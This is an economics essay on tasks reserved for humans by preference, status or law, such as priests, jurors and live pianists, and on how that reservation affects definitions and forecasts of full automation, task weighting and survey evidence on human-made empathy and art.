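# Work Reserved for Humans as a Limit on Automation

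## What does it mean for work to be reserved for humans?

Work is reserved for humans when buyers, an institution or the law accept it only from a person, even if a machine would do it better or more cheaply. A Catholic who wants to confess needs a priest, a court may need a human judge to give its verdict, and most people who buy a ticket to a piano recital expect a human pianist on the stage. Reserved work matters to economists because forecasters of automation usually assume that a machine takes over a task once it does the task well and cheaply enough, and that assumption fails for reserved tasks.

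Piano performance is a good example because a machine can already do it. In September 2006 a Yamaha Disklavier Pro, an acoustic piano that a computer can play, performed Bach's Goldberg Variations in a Toronto concert hall with nobody at the keyboard. A software company called Zenph had used Glenn Gould's 1955 recording to work out when he struck each note and how hard, as NPR's *New Technology Recaptures Pianists of the Past* explains. More than 300 people came, and according to Stereophile's *J.S. BACH* they broke into thunderous applause.

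People will enjoy a concert without a pianist, but they don't seem to want that as a general replacement for live pianists. In EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, the economist Adam Ozimek points out that hotels and bars still hire pianists, although Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895. More than 200,000 people in the United States work as musicians or composers, the most since at least 1850. A reader commented on the essay that the population has grown about four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times, which leaves a little over half as many musicians per head. Machines and recordings therefore replaced much of musicians' work, but not all of it. Musicians who accompanied silent films lost their jobs when films gained soundtracks, while bar pianists kept theirs. Both jobs took much the same skill, but filmgoers were paying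 for the film rather than the live music.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell, also an economist, imagines robots that can play live music just as well as people, with the same imperfections if the audience likes them. Trammell argues that a concert would still need human performers, because employing them is part of what it means to put on a concert. Trammell calls a good or service "human-intrinsic" if it is partly defined by having a human provide it.

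### Jobs, tasks and the fraction machines can do

Economists who study automation usually split a job into tasks and ask whether a machine can do each one. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the example of making a shirt, which involves design, fiber extraction, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing and transport. Either labor or capital (machines and software) can do each task.

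One model puts all tasks on a line of length one. Machines can do the tasks to the left of a boundary, and firms use machines for them. Only people can do the rest. Automation moves the boundary to the right. If the boundary is at 0.6, machines do 60% of the tasks.

Suppose that reserved tasks fill the last tenth of the line. The boundary then cannot move past 0.9, however good the machines become, and this limit is the ceiling. Its height depends on how tasks are weighted. If 10 tasks out of 100 are reserved but they bring in 20% of all wages, the ceiling is 90% by number of tasks and 80% by wages. The human-only share is the part above the ceiling, which is the fraction of all tasks reserved for humans, weighted by a stated measure such as wages or spending. This share may change over time, because in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model new tasks can also appear at the human end of the line,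 and some of those could be reserved as well.

The model does not record *why* a task sits to the right of the boundary, and neither do the data. Most studies start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do at work. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,796 tasks in it, across 1,016 occupations. Researchers then score each task. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scores whether a leading language model with ordinary tools can do the task to a professional standard. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) scores whether an AI agent can at least halve the time the task takes at equal quality. Researchers average the scores, usually weighting them by working time or employment, to get a percentage for an occupation or a whole economy.

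Neither criterion covers whether a customer or judge would accept the result from a machine. In a March 2026 report on the labor market, the AI company Anthropic names pruning trees and representing clients in court as examples of tasks still beyond AI's reach. Better robots would be able to prune trees, but a better model might still not be allowed to represent clients, because courts have rules about who may appear before them.

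### Three other reasons people keep a task

Most tasks that people do today are in human hands for reasons that have nothing to do with reservation.

The plainest reason to reserve work for humans is that machines can't do it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based O\*NET tasks. The workers judged 60% of the answers usable without edits. That share is rising. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models went from 60% in mid-2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, the paper projects 88% to 97% on most of its tasks by 2030. The study excludes purely physical work, where progress depends on robots.

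Cost is another reason. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports an earlier estimate that machines could technically do 80% of computer vision tasks (those that involve interpreting images), but that only 23%, measured by pay, were both feasible and worth automating. Li and colleagues put the figure at about 11% of the pay for such tasks when each firm has to build its own system. The last few points of accuracy cost the most, so a firm often does best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to its staff. But the share worth automating rises steeply once a single provider can sell the same system to every firm.

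Some work also stays with humans simply because adoption is slow. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Anthropic found that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while people actually used its own model, Claude, for 33%.

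Part of that last gap may be work reserved for humans. Raters marked authorizing drug refills as fully open to AI, for example, but Anthropic had not seen Claude doing it. Its report lists legal constraints and human verification steps among the possible reasons for such gaps. If a rule requires a pharmacist or a doctor to sign, the task will look like slow adoption for years but will never move to AI.

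### A test

A task is reserved for humans if someone would still insist on a human even if a machine could do it perfectly and for free, and everyone were already used to having the machine. These conditions exclude tasks that humans still do only because machines can't yet do them, cost too much, or are slow to be adopted. The insistence must come from someone whose refusal counts, which may be the buyer or a court that would not recognize the result.

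Live film accompaniment fails the test because almost nobody missed the musicians once films had their own sound, but playing piano in a bar passes it with at least some customers.

EIG's essay treats waiting tables as a job that firms could have automated but didn't. Tablets for ordering and paying at the table reached 125 Chili's restaurants in 2013, and the United States still has about 1.9 million waiters. But a tablet can't carry plates or mop up a spilled drink, so the survival of waiters is weak evidence of what diners would do if a machine could do everything a waiter does. The player piano is better evidence because it does nearly all of a pianist's job in a hotel lobby.

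The test has two weaknesses. First, nobody can run it for most tasks because the machines don't exist, so the answers rest on guesses about how people would behave around them. Second, people's insistence on a human varies in strength, and a preference is seldom as absolute as a legal requirement can be. For example, a bar owner might pay $200 for a pianist when the machine is free, but refuse to pay $2,000.

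### Susskind's three limits

Daniel Susskind, an economist at Gresham College in London, has a classification of the work that might remain for people even if machines could do every economically useful task more productively. It consists of three limits on automation:

- *General equilibrium limits.* People keep the tasks at which they are least bad compared with machines, because leaving them idle would waste their labor.
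- *Preference limits.* People like some things better when a human does them, which is why they still watch humans play chess.
- *Moral limits.* People believe that a human ought to do some things, such as sentencing a defendant, whatever they would personally like.

The second and third depend on a distinction between process and outcome. The outcome of a task is what it produces, such as a diagnosis, a win at chess, or a completed tax return. The process is how the outcome came about, including who did the work. Someone who cares only about the outcome has no reason to refuse a machine that delivers a better one. A reserved task is therefore one where the process matters to the buyer or to whoever makes the rules. People can be wrong about which of the two they value. A client may say that tax advice needs a personal touch and then happily switch to software, because they wanted the completed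 return all along.

General equilibrium limits come from comparative advantage, an idea from trade theory. They don't depend on whether people care how the work is done.

Suppose there are two tasks, writing reports and cooking meals, and the machine is better at both.

| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 4 |

A machine and a person each have ten hours to work, and people want 40 meals. If the machine cooks, it spends four hours on the meals and writes 360 reports in the other six. The person spends all ten hours writing and adds 10, for a total of 370. If the person cooks instead, the 40 meals take all ten hours and the machine writes 600 reports, which is 230 more. The person should cook, despite being slower at it, because the machine could write six reports in the time it takes to cook a meal, while the person could write only a quarter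 of one.

The work people get through comparative advantage is not reserved for them. Nobody in this example cares who made dinner, and the person has work only because machine hours are scarce and more valuable in other uses. If the machine were free and as plentiful as anyone wanted, there would be no reason to hire the person.

Competition from machines also caps people's pay. If a machine rents for $5 an hour and cooks a meal for 50 cents, a person who cooks four meals an hour can earn at most $2 an hour. If the rent falls to 10 cents, the most that person can earn is 4 cents. That wage still buys four meals, because the price of a meal has fallen too. Trammell's Forethought essay even says that in the most straightforward models, wages rise once machines can do everything, just as Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. But a wage of 4 cents buys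 very little of anything that machines have not made cheap, such as land. In *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) thinks demand for human work may eventually shrink until there is not enough work for everyone.

### Preference, status and law

What remains after setting comparative advantage aside is reservation proper. It has three grounds, which differ slightly from Susskind's limits.

*Preference* is the simplest reason to reserve work for humans. The buyer wants a human involved for its own sake, as a listener may want a human pianist or a dying patient may want another person in the room.

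*Status* is a separate ground for reserving work for humans, although it would fall under preferences in Susskind's scheme. Here the buyer wants human work because it is scarce and other people cannot have it. A hand-stitched suit may be no warmer than a factory-made one, and its owner may hardly care about the tailor. Status is worth separating from other preferences because the demand it creates could disappear for different reasons. A listener's love of live playing does not depend on what the neighbors own, but a mark of status loses its point if everybody has one or if the rich start competing over something else.

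*Law* covers every case in which a rule requires a human, including the rules of bodies such as churches and professional associations. Many of these rules began as the moral convictions that Susskind describes. A conviction that nobody has written into a rule works like a preference, since it binds only the people who hold it, whereas a rule binds everyone, including buyers who would gladly use a machine.

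That last feature makes "reserved task" a broader term than Trammell's human-intrinsic goods or Alex Imas's "relational sector". In *What will be scarce?*, Imas defines the relational sector as the part of the economy in which the human provider is part of what people buy. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, clergy and guides as well as artists, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that human involvement is part of such a product's value. Providing a signature that the law requires but the customer considers a nuisance is a reserved task, but it hardly belongs in the relational sector.

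### Four terms from economics

How much reserved work matters to a whole economy depends on four ideas that economists use all the time.

The *labor share* is the fraction of income paid for human work. For a firm or a country, it is the wage bill divided by value added. In the cooks example, if people work ten hours at $2 an hour and machines now work a thousand hours at $5 an hour, people earn $20 out of $5,020, a labor share of 0.4%. The labor share can fall this low even if an hour's wage buys as much as before.

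The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. Gas ovens and electric ovens replace each other easily, so their elasticity is high. Ovens are a poor substitute for waiters, so a restaurant that buys ten times as many ovens without hiring anyone will serve few extra dinners. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits total output, and a rise in its price increases its share of total spending. Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula for the labor share shows how much the elasticity can matter. Suppose people do half of all tasks, and a unit of work costs four times as much from a person as from a machine. People then receive half of all income if the elasticity is 1, two thirds if it is 0.5, and a fifth if it is 2.

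The *Baumol effect* is the rise in the relative cost of activities whose productivity grows more slowly than productivity elsewhere. A Schubert quartet takes four players as long to perform as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with what they could earn in other work, so concerts become more expensive relative to goods like shirts. If people keep buying concerts anyway, the share of spending that goes to concerts rises too. The effect also occurs in work that isn't reserved for humans. Haircuts, for example, have become relatively expensive because no machine gives a good one. A free robot barber might end that within a few years, but no invention can end the effect for a task that is reserved for humans.

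A *luxury*, in economics, is a good that takes up a larger share of people's budgets as those budgets grow, with prices unchanged. Concerts are a luxury for a household that spends $2 out of $100 on them and would spend $50 out of $1,000, since their share rises from 2% to 5%. If the household would spend only $10 out of $1,000, concerts are a normal good, meaning it buys more of them as it gets richer, but not a luxury, because their share falls to 1%. EIG's essay claims only that the human touch appears to be a normal good, and Ozimek admits that evidence even for this is hard to find.

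## Is full automation well defined?

Full automation is the state in which machines can do every task, but that definition is incomplete without a list of the tasks. For a piano recital, the task could be to produce the music, which a machine did in Toronto in 2006. It could also be to give a human performance of the music, which no machine will ever do, because a machine's performance would not be a human one.

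Tasks can reasonably be described in two ways, which lead to opposite conclusions about full automation. If a forecaster lists every task in the economy by its result alone (a functional description), machines could in principle do everything on the list. But if even one entry specifies a human provider, machines can never do everything on the list, however good they become. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel once took AI researchers' forecasts of full automation at face value. In the Forethought essay, Trammell writes that he now thinks economists should question such forecasts, or even rule out full automation from first principles.

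This is partly a disagreement about words, since nobody disputes what the piano in Toronto did. But people who hear a date for full automation draw conclusions about jobs, wages and power, and those conclusions depend on which list the forecaster had in mind. Forecasters can't solve the problem by always specifying a human, either, because doing so is informative only where somebody insists on one. "Sew a shirt" could always become "sew a shirt by human hand", and by that standard machines have never automated anything.

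### A juror, a priest and a pianist

| | Described by result alone | Described with a human provider |
|---|---|---|
| Juror | Weigh the evidence and decide whether it proves the charge | Judge a fellow citizen as an ordinary member of the public |
| Priest hearing a confession | Listen, advise and console | Absolve the penitent as an ordained priest |
| Concert pianist | Fill the hall with a fine performance of the Goldberg Variations | Play the Goldberg Variations in front of an audience |

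Machines could eventually do everything in the middle column while doing nothing in the right-hand one. But the three cases differ in how easily the result can be separated from the person.

The legal effect of a juror's work depends on the law. A guilty verdict can send someone to prison, but if only a jury's verdict has that effect, a machine's verdict has none. Under such a law, only humans can "deliver a binding verdict", even though that description doesn't mention humans. A legislature could change this without any improvement in machines. So a functional description of jury service has to leave out the legal effect and include only something like "reach the correct conclusion". That is hard to test, because in many trials nobody knows for certain what the correct conclusion was.

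People disagree about what a priest produces by hearing confession. An outsider might say it is the penitent's relief, which a language model could perhaps provide. A Catholic would say it is absolution, which the Church teaches only a priest can give. On the Catholic view, a machine that spoke the same words would produce nothing. But most of a priest's week goes to other work, such as keeping the parish accounts or finding someone to mend the roof, which a machine could do on either view. The occupation therefore mixes reserved tasks with ordinary ones.

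The pianist is the simplest case, because the buyer decides which description applies. A film director who wants Bach behind a scene is buying sound, while someone with a ticket to a recital is buying a performance. Even if the same pianist played the same notes for both, only the recital would be a reserved task.

### How forecasters treat reserved tasks

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023 about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents had to ignore any part of the work in which simply being human is an advantage, "e.g. being accepted as a jury member". They also had to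 consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether it would be adopted.

That instruction in effect defines a job by its function. It excludes one aspect of the juror's work, being acceptable to the court, and keeps the rest. Machines reach the milestone for jurors once they weigh evidence better and more cheaply than jurors do.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, handled the problem differently in a survey from late 2019. Their milestone was the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They told respondents to leave out tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans", so a juror's work doesn't count.

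The difference affects the count. In a hypothetical economy with 100 equally important tasks, ten are reserved for humans. Machines match people's results on 85 of the ordinary tasks and six of the reserved ones.

- With the instruction from Grace and colleagues, machines can do 91 of 100 tasks.
- With the exclusion from Zhang and colleagues, they can do 85 of 90, or 94%, which is past the 90% threshold.
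- Counting only what buyers and courts would accept from a machine, they can do 85 of 100.

These gaps are small because only a tenth of the work is reserved. If 40 of the 100 tasks were reserved, machines that could do the other 60 would pass Zhang and colleagues' threshold with a perfect score, even though two fifths of the tasks would still need a person.

The model of AI takeoff in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) starts from a definition of the tasks AI can "readily" perform, with no exception for tasks reserved for humans. A task qualifies if organizations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes that the AI needs, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. The definition covers only cognitive tasks, meaning any part of the work that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, that includes diagnosing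 the leak and deciding on each movement, but not the purely physical labor.

How this definition applies to reserved work depends on why the work is reserved. Davidson notes that regulation may stop people from using AI for a task that it can readily perform, and the model leaves out such delays. A task reserved by law therefore counts as one that AI can do. The definition is harder to apply to work reserved by preference. If listeners won't pay to hear a machine, no change to anybody's workflow makes a machine recital profitable, so on a strict reading AI can never readily perform one, and the 100% milestone would never be reached. Davidson probably didn't intend that, since Open Philanthropy's summary of the report describes the endpoint as AI that could collectively replace all human cognitive output.

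More recent definitions don't settle the matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by measurable performance on tasks rather than by autonomous pursuit of goals or economic transformation. This favors functional descriptions of work, because advice or a piece of music is easier to score than a congregation's willingness to accept a robot priest. Pascual Restrepo's definition requires computers to be able to perform all economically valuable work, but leaves open whether a computer can perform a recital.

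Surveys of the public can be vaguer still. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) surveyed people in Sweden on whether they expect AI to produce machines that can do "all types of jobs as well as humans", with no instruction about jobs that need a human. Two people who agree completely about what robots will be able to do could therefore answer differently. One might answer yes because she thinks a robot could write excellent sermons, while the other should answer no if he thinks a robot could never be a priest.

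### The 70-year gap

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast of 1,714 respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, while the combined forecast of 774 respondents gave the same chance of full automation of labor by 2116. This 69-year gap is puzzling. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. The earlier surveys, in 2016 and 2022, also produced gaps of more than 60 years.

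Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but list several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made respondents more cautious. They may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to.

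Human-only roles could explain part of the gap only if respondents failed to set them aside, and there is some reason to think this happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the estimate for full automation as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question said the opposite. If people who write about forecasts professionally can read it that way, some respondents probably did too. Those respondents would also have had to consider roles such as priest and juror, because a machine can't be deployed in a role where nobody will accept one. It may also be easier to ignore the human side of an abstract "task" than that of a surgeon pictured at the bedside, though this is speculation.

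The way Grace and colleagues combined the answers could then have magnified the effect. They fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers and averaged the curves. A gamma distribution always reaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent "never", a problem that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their own analysis. Suppose that three respondents in ten thought some jobs would always need a human, so they gave full automation almost no chance within the next century. The other seven would have to average 71% before the combined forecast reached 50%, which could delay the date by decades.

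Another question in the survey provides the best evidence against this explanation. Before forecasting full automation, respondents named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable. If they had been thinking about reserved work, many would presumably have named clergy or judges. The most common categories were computer and mathematical occupations (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment, sports and media (39). Neither the category that contains clergy nor the one that contains judges made the top five. Respondents seem mostly to have named work that they considered difficult, including their own.

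The forecasts were also very sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the probability of a milestone by a given year, and the other half for the year in which it would reach a given probability. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away with the first wording and 17 with the second. Since a change of wording can double the forecast, the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations may not reflect any considered belief about human-only roles. These roles probably explain at most a small part of the gap. A future survey could test this by giving the instruction about juries to only half of its respondents.

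The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. In the year since the previous survey, the forecast date for full automation had moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, and the date for high-level machine intelligence had moved 13 years earlier. As of early 2026, however, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large survey of experts.

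### Four ways to repair the definition

One solution is to describe every task by its function. Researchers can then test machines on these tasks, as Mertens and colleagues did when they had workers judge whether a model's text was good enough for the job. This is the right approach for questions about capability, such as whether an AI could do the work of the researchers who built it.

The weakness of the functional definition, "machines can do everything", is that it is compatible with almost any amount of human employment. Trammell's Forethought essay describes a simple imaginary economy in which machines become so plentiful that people want little more of what machines make. People then value one more concert above another doubling of everything else, and they spend nearly all their money on human performers. Trammell doubts that this will happen, but the example shows that paid work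 could survive full automation in the functional sense.

Forecasters could instead count tasks as buyers and institutions demand them. They would list the recital as a human performance and the film soundtrack as a piece of music. This count helps show how much work will still need a person, which is what someone choosing a career wants to know. Full automation can't happen by this count while anyone insists on a human, so the useful figure is how close machines are to the ceiling. In the example with ten reserved tasks, machines do 85 of the 90 tasks that aren't reserved.

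Counting this way is hard because buyers differ. If 30 hotels out of 100 want a live pianist and the rest would accept a player piano, then "play the piano in a hotel" is neither wholly reserved for humans nor wholly open to machines, and one has to count purchases rather than tasks. The count also mixes changes in taste with changes in technology. If 20 of those 30 hotels stop caring whether the pianist is live, measured automation goes up even though no machine has improved.

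Defining full automation by the labor share, the share of income paid to humans, avoids the need for a list of tasks. Full automation would mean a labor share at or near zero, whatever people were doing. Trammell uses this measure because it suits the essay's questions about inequality and who will have influence over the future. Governments already publish labor share figures.

The labor share is a crude measure of automation, though. It includes the pay of both a priest and a plumber whose work no robot can do yet, so a high labor share may only mean that machines are still bad at most things. It can also fall while people keep the same jobs at the same pay, if the owners of machines get richer. Nor does it show how pay is divided among workers. Trammell points out that the labor share could stay high only because of a few top entertainers, while everyone else's wages shrink toward nothing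 as a fraction of the economy. Most people would find that hard to tell apart from full automation.

The remaining repair is to ask whether machines could keep the economy running without people. Trammell's essay contains a small model of this. Let *K* be the number of robots, *A* the number of new robots that one robot can build in a year if it does nothing else, *s* the fraction of robots that build robots, and *δ* the fraction that wear out each year. The number of robots then changes each year by

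*sAK* − *δK*.

Suppose there are 1,000 robots, *A* is 0.5, *s* is 0.4 and *δ* is 0.1. The 400 robots that build other robots make 200 new ones, 100 old ones wear out, and the year ends with 1,100. The calculation doesn't include human labor, which in Trammell's model matters only for what people consume. The stock of robots can therefore grow by 10% a year while every concert still has a human performer.

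This is probably the most useful definition for studying an AI takeoff, because it identifies the human work that could slow the growth of machines. For example, a concert pianist's refusal to play would disappoint an audience but would not slow a robot factory. But the definition does not show what wages are or how many people have jobs.

The test also requires an assumption about the law. Trammell thinks machines will produce capital goods on their own unless people have a strong preference for human work deep in the supply chain, and few people seem to care who made the parts inside a robot. But the law can require human work even where customers don't care who does it. If a licensed engineer has to approve every new power plant, robots might be able to build the plants but not be allowed to switch them on. Machines could then be capable of running the economy without being legally allowed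 to, so the result of the test depends on whether one assumes that the rules stay in force.

### Fixed and current weights

Anyone who reports a percentage of tasks also has to decide how much each task counts, and when to measure its importance. Davidson's report weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020:

weight of a task = total earnings from doing that task ÷ total earnings from all tasks.

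These weights are fixed, so a task counts the same in 2020 and 2040. The alternative is to update the weights every year. The choice can make an enormous difference for reserved tasks.

Suppose that in the base year people spend $90 on ordinary tasks and $10 on reserved ones, and that all of this money goes to wages. Machines then take over every ordinary task, and the price of those tasks falls to a tenth of what it was. People buy six times as much, but their spending on ordinary tasks falls to $54, and their spending on reserved tasks rises to $36.

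| Weights | Share of tasks automated | Human-only share |
|---|---|---|
| Base-year wages or spending | 90% | 10% |
| Current spending | 60% | 40% |
| Current wages | 0% | 100% |

All three rows describe the same economy. The last row shows why tasks should not be weighted by current wages. A fully automated task pays no wages, so it gets no weight, and the measure could never show any progress in automation. Weighting by current spending is more sensible, but it can also give strange results. If machines became even cheaper and spending on ordinary tasks fell to $36, the automated share would drop from 60% to 50%, even though machines still did all the same tasks.

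Open Philanthropy's summary also says that Baumol effects will shrink the fraction of GDP that goes to tasks after AI automates them. Because the measure uses 2020 weights, this shrinkage doesn't change the measured level of automation. This helps in tracking what AI can do, since the percentage rises only when AI becomes able to do something new. But it makes the measure less useful for studying reserved work, because human-only tasks that start at 10% still count as 10% even if people come to spend nearly half their money on them.

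Even with a fixed base year, the weights depend on what is measured. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account of Davidson's model, gives the weights as shares of output in 2020 rather than of earnings. If a recital takes in $10,000 and the pianist receives $3,000 of it, weighting by earnings counts the $3,000, whereas a measure of output may also count what the hall and the piano contribute. Reserved work that relies on expensive buildings or equipment would count for more by output than by earnings.

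Fixed weights also miss work that did not exist in the base year. Open Philanthropy's summary acknowledges that new tasks appear in the economy over time. If accountants who lost their jobs to AI found work in some new kind of live performance, that work would have zero weight in the 2020 figures, however much audiences paid for it.

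## Which work do people prefer humans to do?

For *Performance or Principle*, a working paper from October 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about automating 940 occupations. Given what AI could do at the time, most respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations. The figure rose to 58% when they imagined an AI that outperformed people at much lower cost. But respondents still opposed automating about 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, because they found it morally repugnant, according to the abstract in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026).

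In the survey described in *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each respondent rated ten randomly chosen occupations, for a total of 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. Respondents read each occupation's O\*NET title and description, then answered whether AI should assist with its core tasks and whether AI should take them over. They answered once for current AI and once for an imagined, superior AI.

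People who change their minds between the two scenarios were objecting to AI's performance. For example, someone might oppose an AI transportation planner today but accept a better and cheaper one. Friis and Riley measured objections of principle with a separate scale of seven statements, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7 and classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate if the 95% confidence interval around its average score (roughly, the range that allows for chance in who rated it) lay entirely above the midpoint of 4.

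Clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges (5.62) and athletes (5.52). File clerks scored 2.17. The top jobs serve purposes as different as comfort, legal judgment and entertainment, so people evidently have several reasons for wanting a human.

The 12% figure depends partly on the size of the survey. With 25 ratings per occupation, the confidence interval would extend about 0.8 points either side of the average if the standard deviation were two points. An occupation that averaged 4.7 would then miss the cutoff, although most people would probably call that rating a moral objection. A larger survey would classify more of these borderline occupations, so 12% could be too low. The figure is also a share of occupations and doesn't account for how many people work in each.

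A bigger problem is that people's attitudes may not predict what they would buy. Respondents judged what should happen to a whole occupation, without facing a price or choosing for themselves. An atheist may find robot clergy repugnant but still never pay for a human priest. Conversely, most people may accept robot bartenders while enough customers insist on a human to keep many bartenders in work.

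Asking about whole occupations also misses the distinctions people make between tasks within a job. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they give to generative AI. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the lecture, because "That wouldn't be my contribution." A marketer would use it for infographics but not for pictures of products on sale, because those could affect customers' trust. Experiments on particular tasks are therefore more informative than the survey, and the best are about care, performance and religion.

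### Care

Susskind gives empathy as one reason to prefer a human, and divides it into understanding what someone feels and feeling it with them. Machines have become good at understanding what people feel. If a patient wants someone to share the feeling, a machine can't do that unless it has feelings itself.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested how much it matters whether people believe a human is replying to them. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations from their own lives and received AI-written replies. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from a human and others that it came from AI. Participants found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them.

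The effect is real but moderate. In the first study, participants waited 60 seconds while either an AI or another person was supposedly writing to them. Those given a "human" reply rated its empathy 0.34 standard deviations higher on average, which means that a random member of that group would give a higher rating than a random member of the AI group about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a newer language model and 272 participants and found a gap of 0.47 standard deviations. Both groups still rated the replies highly, at about 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label.

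Rubin and colleagues also varied the kind of empathy in the reply. The label made almost no difference when the AI focused on understanding the participant's feelings, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* The gap appeared when the reply expressed shared feeling or concern. People will accept that a machine has understood them but discount its claim to care, as one would expect if Susskind's distinction is right.

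In those experiments the human label was false, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) used true labels in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Participants picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and received a reply from that source. In the first three studies they imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. In the fourth they described events from their own lives.

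| Study | Participants | Choices that went to the human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined situations, replies from student assistants | 152 | 57% | 0.89 |
| 2. The same, with college students choosing | 196 | 58% | 0.83 |
| 3. Human replies selected for quality | 195 | 62% | 0.18 |
| 4. Participants' own situations, replies from paid strangers | 148 | 58% | 0.26 |

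People chose humans more often, although they rated the AI replies as more empathic. In the first two studies they had 20 chances to notice the difference, so they must have wanted something from humans besides a good reply. But the preference was weak, since about 40% of choices went to AI even though choosing a human required nothing extra. In the first and fourth studies, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time.

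Wenger and colleagues point out that their human writers were strangers, and that people might value empathy far more from someone they know. That is surely true of a friend or a spouse, but for paid work the relevant comparison is with a therapist or a nurse, who starts as a stranger and may come to know the patient well over months. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether people value empathy more as that kind of relationship develops.

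*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people felt equally heard by humans and by AI when both were accurately labeled. The AI wrote better replies, but knowing that an AI wrote them made people feel less heard, and the two effects cancelled out. If the label's effect stays the same size while AI replies improve, people will feel more heard by AI than by humans.

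However, even a better chatbot can't provide some of what people want from a human. Rubin and colleagues let participants choose between getting an AI reply immediately and waiting for a human one, and many chose to wait. Some waited even when a person would only read their story and not reply, so all they gained by waiting was a human's attention.

### Chess, art and music

Susskind gives two other reasons to prefer a human, one aesthetic and one about achievement. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel, for example, admire the ceiling partly because a person painted it. People also enjoy watching others push against the limits of human ability, so a race between two robots would be less exciting than an Olympic final, even if the robots were faster.

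Chess is a good test because machines are clearly better at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov had wondered whether professional tournaments and sponsors would survive such a defeat, and then put his hopes in "centaur" chess, in which a human and a program play as a team. For some years such teams could beat a program playing alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero trained by playing against itself for no more than a day, then beat the best existing chess program in a hundred-game match without losing a game. It is no longer clear that a program plays better with a human's help.

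Anyone who wants to know the best chess move now asks a computer, so machines have completely taken over that part of the game. Yet by the end of 2022 chess was more popular than at any time since Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky in 1972. Spectators care about which of two humans will win, and people have kept that part of the game.

People watch chess tournaments to see a contest between people, and stronger programs don't offer a better version of that. This interest in human achievement protects chess players and athletes, and probably some musicians, but we shouldn't expect it to protect most jobs. A patient with an infection doesn't care which doctor can identify it unaided, so achievement gives a hospital no reason to keep a worse diagnostician.

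Evidence for the aesthetic reason comes mostly from experiments with labels, which *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews. When researchers told participants that AI had made a painting, participants liked it less and rated it less beautiful, profound and valuable than when they thought a human had made the same painting. The AI label lowered ratings even when participants said they couldn't tell human and AI works apart. Ratings of how creative and awe-inspiring the work was fell more among people who believed that only humans can be creative. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work and its connection to the person who made it.

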